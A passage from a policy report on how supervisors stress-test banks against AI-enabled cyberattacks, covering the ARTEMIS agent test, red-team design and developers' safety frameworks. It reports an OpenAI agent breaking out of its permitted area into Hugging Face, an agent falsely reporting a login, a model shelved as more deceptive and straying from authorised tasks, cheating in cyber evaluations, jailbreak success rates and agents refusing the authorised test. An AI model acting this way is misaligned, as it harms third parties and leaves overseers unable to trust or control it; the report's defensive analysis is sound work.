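| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

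The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the version with only GPT-5 beat five. Three other agent systems found nothing because two refused the task and one got stuck while exploring the network.

A much larger share of the AI's reports were false alarms. The published percentages imply that about 2 of the professionals' 71 reports were wrong, compared with about 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

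The people and the agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble with the interface, reported some minor faults in the same tool and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not load its page. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once. They concluded that it had more difficulty recognising an opportunity than carrying out the attack.

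The AI agents' cost advantage is smaller than the $18 an hour in Lin and colleagues' summary suggests. That figure is for the weaker version. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 they give for a professional. The $18 and $59 cover only the fees for the AI models, but a researcher also watched the agents throughout, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. If a bank paid one professional to supervise one $59 agent, the total would be about twice the cost of a professional working alone.

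The ARTEMIS test is good evidence that an AI agent could find serious flaws on a large live network in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how one would do against a bank. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the test did not measure whether the agents could stay hidden. The professionals had ten hours, while an ordinary penetration test takes one or two weeks and gives people time to build on what they find. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once. Its designers also wrote the scoring rules, and weighting severity and difficulty differently could have changed the rankings.

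The models are now more than a year old, and later ones have done far better on benchmarks. In one comparison that the Bank of England cited in its July stability report, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, about 70 times faster than a human expert, who would need 12 hours. In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury stated that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and scale and at lower cost. If they are right, a red team without AI is weaker than the attackers banks should expect, at least at technical tasks. But a bank cannot infer from a faster exploit how many false alarms the newer models would raise or how soon its defenders would notice them.

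### Granting the ability by assumption

A bank can test some of the consequences of a future model before that model exists. In the forward-looking scenario, the bank can give testers a leg-up by granting them the access that the imagined model would have gained.

The control team could grant this access in stages. In one version, the testers begin with an ordinary employee's account. If the defenders catch them, the testers start again with access to a server, then with an administrator's account. At each stage they record how far they got and how long the defenders took to react. The bank then knows how much a new model would have to achieve before an important service was at risk, without predicting when such a model will arrive.

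The control team can also use leg-ups to imitate some of the breadth of an AI attack. It can give the testers three ways in on the same day and watch whether the defenders look for the other two after closing the first. Many defenders would probably assume the first was the only one, since that is often a reasonable assumption about a human intruder with limited time.

But a leg-up makes the attack quieter than it would really be. An agent that breaks in by itself may fail dozens of times first and leave traces that an alert employee would notice, while testers who receive a valid account leave no such traces. The test can therefore be too hard on the bank at the point of entry and too easy afterwards, because human testers move more slowly than the imagined attacker.

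After the secret phase, the testers could partly correct for the slower speed of their attack. In the joint exercise with the defenders, they could script the route they found and run it at the pace of an AI agent. The bank would then learn whether its automatic controls react in time and how many minutes its staff need to disconnect a system. The exercise would not show whether staff would notice an unexpected attack on an ordinary night, because by then they know about the test.

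Neither method shows that the assumed ability is realistic. If the control team grants access that no model could obtain, the bank may spend money on an unlikely problem. The bank should therefore write down what the imagined model can do and why experts consider that possible.

### Giving the red team a model

A red team that uses AI can reproduce some of an AI-enabled attacker's speed and breadth instead of having to assume them. ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once and investigated new leads in the background, while one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Human testers could leave the search to the agents and do what they are better at, such as deceiving employees, recognising false alarms and deciding which weakness matters to the bank.

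As with benchmarks, the result also depends on the software around the model, which the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* calls its harness. In the ARTEMIS comparison, GPT-5 beat half the professionals in one harness and two of them in another, and in a third it came last among the agents and people that found anything. A bank that withstands an AI-assisted red team may have good defences, or the testers may have had a poor harness. The final report should therefore name the model and describe the harness, the time limit and the budget.

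To measure the effect of a jump, a tester could run the old and new models in the same harness against the same copy of the bank's network. If the old model reaches two of ten flags and the new one reaches six, the four additional flags show which defences had worked only because the attacker was weak. Each model would need several runs, since an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Lin and colleagues also want to build copies of networks so that researchers can repeat their tests.

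A copy of the bank's systems is safe to break, but it lacks the bank's employees, its old and forgotten equipment, and the thousands of ordinary events that can hide an attacker. The comparison can show what the new model adds technically, but the live test is still needed to find out whether anyone notices the attack.

Even the best AI-assisted test is limited to existing models that the testers are allowed to use, so it shows only the minimum an attacker could do today. It can't show what the next model will do, except through the same kind of assumption as a leg-up.

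### Testing all year round

Agents do not need rest, so a bank can run them continuously between its large tests. After a sudden capability jump, the bank can repeat the same checks with the new model as soon as it has access. At the $18 hourly rate, an agent running around the clock would cost about $160,000 a year in model fees. Lin and colleagues put the average salary of an American penetration tester, who works normal hours, at about $125,000.

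The cheaper version of ARTEMIS produced about five false reports in ten hours, though. If an agent kept up that rate for ten hours every working day, the bank's staff would have to check about 1,250 false reports a year. The rate would probably fall as the agent ran out of new things to report, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But if the bank already has a backlog of real flaws, checking false reports would take its specialists away from fixing them.

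Continuous testing is best at finding technical openings, such as a misconfigured server newly connected to the internet. It is a poor test of the defenders. If a harmless agent sets off alarms every night, employees will learn to ignore them, which could help a real attacker. The bank could exclude the agent's known addresses from its alarms, but then the test would no longer cover detection. Continuous testing also cannot replace the parts of a large test that involve deceiving people, which Lin and colleagues prohibited as unsafe for their agents.

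### New designs in London and Hong Kong

Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing capabilities. The Bank has not published a design or date. UK Finance reported in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both CBEST and STAR-FS, the lighter version for other firms.

An important decision for the update will be how much evidence a scenario needs. CBEST has based its simulated attacks on current threats, so it is hard to include an attacker nobody has yet seen. The Bank wrote in its July stability report that frontier AI may change what counts as a severe but plausible scenario by making faster, larger and more correlated disruption more credible. If the Bank applies that reasoning to CBEST, intelligence companies could base scenarios on the capabilities new models show in the laboratory, as well as on how criminals have already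 used older models.

The Bank could draw such scenarios from the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which it launched in July. There, financial firms with access to advanced models meet regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. These firms have seen what the models can do to their own systems, often before criminals have similar tools. Their experience could make CBEST's intelligence less dependent on past attacks. The updated CBEST would still test one firm at a time unless the Bank also changed that, so it would not measure how many firms a capability jump could bring down at once.

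The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) is developing a Cyber Resilience Testing Framework to examine how banks respond and recover after an attacker has got in. According to the HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), the framework will complement existing programmes that focus on detection and prevention. The HKMA is designing it with a working group of the local banking association and aims to first try it with selected institutions in late 2026.

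Like other tests that begin after a breach, the recovery test can't show whether a new model would make a breach more likely. Hong Kong's existing attack simulation, iCAST, could help with this. An iCAST red team could find out which systems an intruder can reach, and the recovery test could then begin with the loss of those systems. The bank would have to recover from damage that the red team had shown to be possible, which is harder to dismiss than an invented scenario. The HKMA has not announced a link between the two tests.

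Recent incidents suggest that either test would have to include suppliers. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, said the authority had received 18 reports of cyber incidents so far in 2026, according to the Hong Kong news report *金管局:銀行未有遭入侵通報* (信報財經新聞). In all 18, attackers had struck an outside supplier and exposed bank customers' data. No bank had reported a successful intrusion into its own systems, though some intrusions may have gone unnoticed. A red team that tested only the banks' own computers could not have found the weakness behind any of the 18 incidents.

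### Keeping an AI tester under control

An AI agent, like a person, can accidentally damage a live system. Even scanning a large network can slow down important services. Lin and colleagues could stop their agents in three independent ways: by ending the program, shutting down its computer or cutting its network connection. None of their agents left the permitted area, but OpenAI's agent did in July, when it broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An agent testing a bank could similarly follow a connection into a payment system or a supplier's network, where the bank has no right to authorise a test.

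Crisanto and colleagues recommend activity logs, limits on what an agent can reach, human approval for high-impact actions, and a reliable way to stop the agent. These are sensible precautions, but waiting for approval slows the attack. If an agent could finish an attack in an hour, but ten of its actions each need a 15-minute approval, the attack takes three and a half hours. The testers can subtract the waiting time in their report, but the defenders have still had two and a half extra hours to notice an alarm. To test its reaction to a very fast attack, a bank may have to use a copy of its network, or a small part of the live network whose loss it could tolerate.

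### Which models testers can use

The strongest models are often the hardest for testers to obtain. Developers offer them first to selected defenders, and a red-team company may not qualify, or may qualify in only one country. Ordinary versions can refuse the work, as Claude Code did in the university test, although ARTEMIS used some of the same underlying models without a refusal. Testers can also lose access, as foreign users did in June when a US order cut them off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A European red team whose attack plan relied on one of those models would have lost its main tool partway through a 12-week test.

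Price is a smaller obstacle for a large bank. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate that a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Testers who cannot get a frontier model can use an open-weight one. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they are a fair stand-in for an ordinary criminal's tools but too weak to represent a state with a stolen frontier model. The control team can make up part of the difference with leg-ups. Open-weight models also suit a secret test because the bank can run them on its own computers, whereas using a commercial model normally means sending details of the bank's network and weaknesses to the developer.

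### Flaws that belong to somebody else

An AI-assisted red team will find more flaws that the bank cannot repair itself. Human red teams mostly exploited the bank's own mistakes, such as a password in a spreadsheet, but an AI-assisted team may discover an unknown flaw in a vendor's product that many banks use. The bank wants to keep the test confidential, the vendor needs time to write a patch, and the other banks would like to know about the flaw immediately.

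According to Crisanto and colleagues, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, which limited what the company could publish. By 22 May the model had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers, according to the July stability report. A single bank's test would find far fewer flaws, but even one could put competitors at risk if the report leaked or the vendor was slow to fix it.

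The parties should therefore agree before the attack who will tell the vendor, how long the bank will wait, and when the authority may warn others without naming the source. Otherwise the authority might learn from one bank's test that twenty others are exposed, and it would have no agreed way to warn them. The British forum could pass on such warnings, as could the task force on AI-driven cyber risks that the HKMA has set up with banks, government departments and outside experts.

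### Banks that no red team visits

Smaller banks mostly fall outside these programmes. In Hong Kong, the HKMA expected an iCAST test only from banks with medium or high inherent risk, according to an older circular reproduced by regalert.today. Banks had warned the HKMA that there might not be enough qualified assessors, so it began with about 30 institutions, including the major retail banks.

AI could ease this shortage. Running the cheaper version of ARTEMIS for 16 hours cost less than $300 in model fees, which almost any bank could afford. But someone still has to supervise the agent, recognise its false alarms and fix the flaws it finds. The July stability report notes that smaller firms often have fewer cyber specialists and less capacity to absorb such work. A cheap test that produces a long list of uncertain findings could leave a small bank with more work and little idea where to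 start.

Many small banks also rely on outside companies for much of their software. A supervisor might achieve more with one thorough AI-assisted test of a supplier that fifty of these banks use than with fifty quick tests of the banks themselves. The supplier could check the findings once and repair the shared product for everyone. Each bank would then need only a lighter test of what it controls, such as its employees' accounts and its connection to the supplier. The arrangement depends on the supplier's consent or on legal powers over it, and it would miss weaknesses in how a particular bank had set up the product.

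## How quickly a test goes out of date

Supervisors fix the assumptions of every test on a particular date, whether they use people, AI agents or a questionnaire to examine the bank. They then rely on the results until the next test, while AI models keep improving.

The Bank of England launched its current cyber and operational stress test in April 2026 and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027, about 15 months later. The test concerns the failure of a cloud provider, so only its timetable is relevant here. In the month it began, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Crisanto and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 50 days after the security version of GPT-5.5. By the end of November, more than half a year before the Bank's findings are due, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

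The gaps between tests are even longer. The Bank published the findings of its 2022 test in March 2023 and those of its 2024 test in July 2025, 27 months apart. EU law allows up to three years between penetration tests.

### The arithmetic

If an ability doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(*t*/*D*)

The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates of how fast the time horizon was doubling before the spring jump. The time horizon is the length of hacking task that a model can reliably complete.

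| Interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to findings, Bank of England 2026 test | 15 | 3.7 times | 9 times |
| Between the Bank's last two sets of findings | 27 | 10 times | 54 times |
| Between EU penetration tests | 36 | 23 times | about 200 times |

These figures measure task length, not harm. Nine times Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes is 2.4 hours, and 200 times is 54 hours, or more than a working week. An attacker whose model can work alone for a week is more dangerous, but not 200 times more. If a bank leaves a password in a spreadsheet, a model with a 16-minute horizon may be all the attacker needs. At a better-protected bank, a small improvement could be decisive if it lets the model finish the last step of an attack.

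The trend may also change. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The longest task AISI used takes an expert 12 hours, so it could not use those tasks to confirm a time horizon of 54 hours.

The estimated pace also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. For models released over the previous year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with the usual 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would cut the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9 and raise growth over three years from 200-fold to nearly 5,000-fold. A forecast that changes so much with one test setting is a poor basis for describing an attacker three years ahead.

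With a larger token allowance, one recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, that sixfold increase would otherwise take about a year. A well-funded attacker may therefore already have capabilities that a poorer one would get only after another year of progress.

The formula is more useful in reverse, for choosing how often to test. Suppose a supervisor accepts that attackers' time horizon may grow to four times what the scenario assumed. That is two doublings, so the scenario lasts 16 months at the slower pace and 9.4 months at the faster one. A 15-month test would just fit at the slower pace, but at the faster one it would be out of date before the supervisor published any results. A three-year interval between tests would stay within the limit only if the time horizon took at least 18 months to double.

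### Skill dates faster than damage

How much this growth matters depends on what the scenario specifies. A scenario written for a bank in early 2026 might assume that criminals need a week to turn a published patch into an exploit and cannot find unknown flaws by themselves. A single new model could make those assumptions wrong. A second scenario, written for the same bank at the same time, might assume that the bank has lost its account database and has to rebuild it. This would still be a useful test in 2029, because the bank would still have to find a clean backup, check the data and reconnect to the payment system.

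Cyber stress tests go out of date more slowly than penetration tests, whose results depend on the attacker's skill. But a penetration test's findings can remain valid after its scenario is out of date. If a red team got in with an exposed password, a stronger attacker could do the same, so the finding holds until the bank fixes the problem. If the red team failed to get in, a stronger attacker might still succeed a year later, so a supervisor should check when the test was run and which tools the red team used.

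A scenario that starts with a lost service still contains numbers that go out of date, such as the length of the outage. A two-day outage may become a two-week one if attackers return through the same flaw or the supplier has no patch yet. AI can also shorten an outage. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The outage assumed in a scenario may therefore be too long or too short.

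The number of firms in trouble at once can change during a single test. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and a fifteen-month test lasts at least twice that long. A designer might reasonably assume one victim when only a few trusted firms have a model, but by the time the findings appear, anyone may be able to download a similar one.

Assumptions about how much time staff have to make decisions also go out of date, and real attacks provide some evidence of this. CrowdStrike put the average time criminals took to move from one computer to the next at 29 minutes in 2025. According to Crisanto and colleagues, this was a 65% increase in speed on the year before, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. A 2024 scenario that gave staff 40 minutes to disconnect the first computer would have been fair at the time, but too generous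 a year later. That change came before Mythos Preview, and the average covers only the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw.

### A test that nobody updated

American supervisors ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac every quarter but failed to notice that it was out of date. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines this test of the two companies, which held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages in 2008.

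The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, spent almost a decade developing a stress test for the two companies and began using it to set capital requirements in 2002. The test measured whether each company could survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. Some prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

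Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters until June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

OFHEO had kept three important things fixed:

- **The model.** OFHEO estimated how borrowers behave from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never repeated the estimate or added information such as credit scores, although lending practices changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted.
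- **The scenario.** House prices fell by 11% from their peak in the test and by almost 18% in reality. The scenario even had prices rising for the first two and a half years, a period in which new loans become more likely to default.
- **The loans.** The test covered only mortgages that the companies already had. More than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so earlier rounds of the test missed many of the worst loans.

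Frame and colleagues then reran part of the test with a model that they updated every quarter and extended with the missing information. Under OFHEO's own scenario, this model's expected losses exceeded the legal minimum for capital in the second quarter of 2007, over a year before the companies failed. The original model's projected losses did not exceed the minimum until the third quarter of 2008, when the improved model's were seven times as high.

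Given the actual fall in house prices, the improved model would have produced a warning in late 2006, but no supervisor could have known in advance how prices would move. The extra year of warning from better data is therefore fairer evidence of what updating could have achieved. Frame and colleagues also note that a scenario milder than reality does not by itself make a test bad, since a test severe enough to prevent every possible failure could cost more than it saved.

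OFHEO had reasons not to update the test. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so the agency published every equation and parameter, and any change needed another public consultation. The two companies also had powerful supporters in Congress, which set OFHEO's budget each year. Frame and colleagues argue that full publication turned the test into "a compliance exercise" and would have let the companies take risks that the model did not capture.

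OFHEO's test is only partly comparable to cyber tests. OFHEO received new mortgage data every quarter and could have re-estimated its model, whereas no data exist on attacks that use an AI model nobody has used yet. OFHEO's results also fed directly into a legal capital requirement. Supervisors can rewrite a cyber scenario between rounds without changing a regulation, because no such formula depends on the results.

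Cyber tests are mostly secret, which makes them easier to change but harder to check. Frame and colleagues could rebuild OFHEO's model and find its faults because OFHEO had published it. If a supervisor reused an outdated cyber scenario, outsiders might never find out.

The closest parallel is the loans that OFHEO left out. A cyber test examines the systems a bank has on the day of the test. If the bank moves its payments to a new supplier six months later, the old result is little help in judging the new arrangement, even if attackers have not improved. Frequent testing would catch that change, but it would not have helped OFHEO, which ran the same outdated model 24 times.

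### Keeping part of the test the same

Supervisors can update a test and still track progress by dividing the scenario into a fixed core and a changeable module. The core might be a lost account database and a payments deadline. The module would set the number of other victims, the hours available and whether the attackers return, and supervisors would rewrite it shortly before each test.

Writing the scenario late helps because drafts also go out of date. The ECB sent banks a draft of its 2024 scenario almost six months before the launch. If the AI time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold in that time. But a last-minute module would leave banks little time to check the scenario against their own systems. A compromise would be to show them the core early and leave only the numbers to be set later.

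Supervisors also need to run the old and new modules together once, so they can separate a change in a bank's performance from the effect of a harsher test. Suppose a bank restores payments in 30 hours in one test and 40 hours in the next, which has a harsher module. If the bank also repeats the old module and now needs 24 hours, the supervisor can tell that it improved by six hours and that the harsher conditions added 16.

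Repeating the same core in each round means extra work for every bank. Banks can also rehearse for it, so after a few rounds a bank may be very good at restoring one particular database and no better at restoring the rest. Supervisors would eventually have to replace the core, and results from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

### Retesting after a jump

A supervisor could also commit in advance to retest after specific events, such as a model scoring more than six months ahead of the trend or a confirmed leak of a restricted model. Mythos Preview was nearly eight months ahead by a rough estimate, so it would have triggered a retest in April 2026 under the six-month rule. Committing in advance also makes it harder to put off a retest that is inconvenient or unpopular.

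It is hard to find a measurement reliable enough to trigger a retest. A benchmark run with a small token budget may miss a jump. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a trigger based on shorter runs would never have gone off. A score already near the top of its scale cannot show the next jump either. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer instead of carrying out the attack, the supervisor may order a retest for a jump that did not happen.

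The rule also must not be triggered too often. If a fourfold rise in the time horizon since the last test were enough to trigger it, the faster trend would do so every 9.4 months, before a 15-month test had finished.

Leaks are simpler to define but harder to notice, because thieves do not announce them, whereas the release of an open-weight model is public and has a date. The four-to-seven-month lag gives supervisors some time to prepare. They can start planning when a developer announces a powerful restricted model and run the retest when an open-weight equivalent appears. They cannot count on the full lag, however, because a theft would shorten it.

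The largest drawback of retesting is probably test fatigue. After a jump, a bank's best security specialists have to install patches as well as answer the supervisor's questions. The ECB recognised this in July when it postponed its annual technology questionnaire by five months. Board directors may also take a fourth urgent retest less seriously if no attack followed the first three.

Retests therefore have to be small. The ECB's 2024 test asked 109 banks 395 questions each, which comes to about 43,000 answers. Asking 20 questions of only the 28 banks it examined most closely would produce 560 answers. Such a retest could show whether those banks' recovery plans still work with less time and more victims, but it would miss problems at the other 81 banks.

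The action plans that the ECB (2026) requested were quicker than a full test, since banks had to submit them less than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. But a plan is weaker evidence than a test, because a bank can promise to patch within three days long before it can do so.

### Shorter inspections

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has chosen to shorten some of its inspections. Its president, Mark Branson, announced the new "IT spotlight" division about five weeks after Mythos Preview and warned that the new models would exploit flaws ever faster (The Star, *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks*, 2026).

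Branson's main argument is that BaFin can complete more short inspections than full reviews and so respond better to current developments, as FStech's *BaFin warns of increasing cyber risks as it increases tech inspections* reports. BaFin does not appear to have published how long these inspections take. Suppose a team needs 12 weeks for a full review and two for a short inspection. In a year of 48 working weeks, it could complete four full reviews or 24 short inspections. Covering 48 banks would take the team 12 years with full reviews and two years with short inspections.

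A short inspection suits questions that a jump makes urgent, such as how quickly a bank can patch an internet-facing system. Inspectors can check the records of the last ten critical patches instead of relying on the bank's stated target. They are much less likely to discover in a short inspection that the payment system and its backup depend on the same password, because finding this requires tracing one service through many systems.

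The results are also difficult to compare. If inspectors look at patching in spring and backups in autumn, they cannot tell whether the banks visited in autumn are better or worse than the others. BaFin could repeat one topic each year at a few banks to track a trend, but that would use up some of the visits it had gained. A supervisor that chooses topics in reaction to the latest incident may also send every team to look for the same weakness while attackers use another.

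### Hearing from evaluators sooner

Evaluators of AI models work much faster than supervisors. AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its assessment of GPT-5.5 a week after that model's public release. The Bank of England drew on AISI's tests in its July stability report, as UK Finance notes, but by then the model that had prompted most of the concern was three months old.

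AISI tests some models before release, so it could share early results with a few scenario writers at the Bank. They could then adjust the number of victims or the hours available before the test went out to firms. Even a few weeks' notice would be valuable if the module was almost ready. Notice would be of little use for a test already under way, unless the supervisor was willing to change the questions after some banks had answered them.

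Early test results can understate or overstate the threat from a model. The later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial site that the version AISI first tested had failed to complete, so a scenario based on the first results would have been too mild. But a developer might add safeguards before release that make the public model less useful to criminals than the tested one. Supervisors would need to ask which version AISI tested, with what token budget and which safeguards on.

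Secrecy is likely to be the hardest condition. Developers voluntarily let AISI test unreleased models, and some might share less if they expected the results to reach financial supervisors. Officials who received the results could not easily explain a sudden change in a scenario. They might know in March that banks should patch a certain kind of system faster, but be unable to tell the banks why until the developer's announcement in April.

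## How AI developers test for dangerous capabilities

AI developers find out what a new model can do before any outside evaluator, because they test it during training. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

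Each developer writes its own rules for dangerous-capability evaluations, in a document usually called a frontier safety framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks have influenced the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. A developer can still rewrite its framework at short notice. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

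### From threat model to release decision

A developer begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to serious harm. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which that harm becomes much more likely, and chooses tests that should reveal whether a model has reached it. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability (called elicitation), for instance by giving it better tools or switching off its refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features developers' policies share. If a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before going further.

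OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet |

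OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's framework covers only extreme harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that stopped wage payments at twelve banks for a week would probably fall short of that. OpenAI also has safeguards against lesser harms, but a financial supervisor cannot assume that a model below the thresholds is harmless to banks.

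### What the three frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though an Anthropic model prompted most of the supervisors' warnings. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, so a missing threshold does not imply a lack of caution. But outsiders have no published threshold for judging that decision or the later one to release Fable 5 to everyone.

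Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed for progress between tests by aiming to keep a sixfold buffer before a dangerous threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If Anthropic retested after each fourfold increase, a model that barely passed one test would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold at the next. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

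Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. AI's time horizon for hacking tasks could more than double in six months, but Anthropic's current policy does not require a margin for such growth.

Anthropic's policy defines an acceleration in AI progress quite precisely. One of its tests for automated research is whether AI capabilities are advancing at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, because two years of progress would fit into one. Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly and admits that it is difficult to put into practice.

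OpenAI tests models during development and before release, using automated evaluations that it can repeat often and occasional deeper studies. It also created a safety margin by starting to plan as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on one set of hacking challenges had just risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The assumption proved useful within about two months, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

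Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists three kinds of misuse, which are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The company runs early-warning evaluations that should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before that point as part of ordinary development. These measures leave a sensible margin if capability rises gradually, but a large enough jump between two tests could take a model past both the warning point and the critical level.

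### Scenarios in the EU code

Developers can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to identify systemic risks, meaning harms large enough to affect society as a whole, and to write scenarios for each. Cyberattack is one of four risks that every signatory has to consider. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, then uses them to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

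The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment and for tests that underestimated its capabilities. Anthropic's old buffer addressed the same problem with a fixed number, which the code does not set.

Developers and supervisors use scenarios for different purposes. The ECB told banks that their databases were corrupt and asked what they would do next. Under the code, a developer writes a scenario to work out how its model could cause harm, and nobody has to act it out. Because developers write their own scenarios, two companies can examine the same risk under very different assumptions, as the banks could in the ECB's geopolitical exercise.

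OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the AI Act, while the company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, so one model may have to meet both definitions.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after testing it with benchmarks and with attacks led by its own experts. Astra got a perfect score on the older ExploitBench, so that benchmark could not measure further progress. On the replacement, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the experts' tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

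On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The threshold refers to many critical systems, but the two published examples involve one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra met it, and chose the more cautious answer. A company that wanted to avoid delays could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

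OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests that used known tricks for getting around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is not enough by itself, because a persistent attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting at least one answer. This overstates the risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches suspicious accounts.

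OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra but initially limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that selected organisations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and software developers.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused some training for two weeks after the July incident and held back certain larger runs for longer, but continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical. OpenAI could argue that it had set the new standards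 by then and that the halt applied only once it was sure of the level. Outsiders cannot check this because the published framework contains no Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework in August.

### Models that companies held back

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

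A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. A newer version can evidently behave worse than the one before, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic has also delayed a model because of its tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay because the filters against misuse were not good enough for such a capable model, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also limited its own employees' use of the model, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

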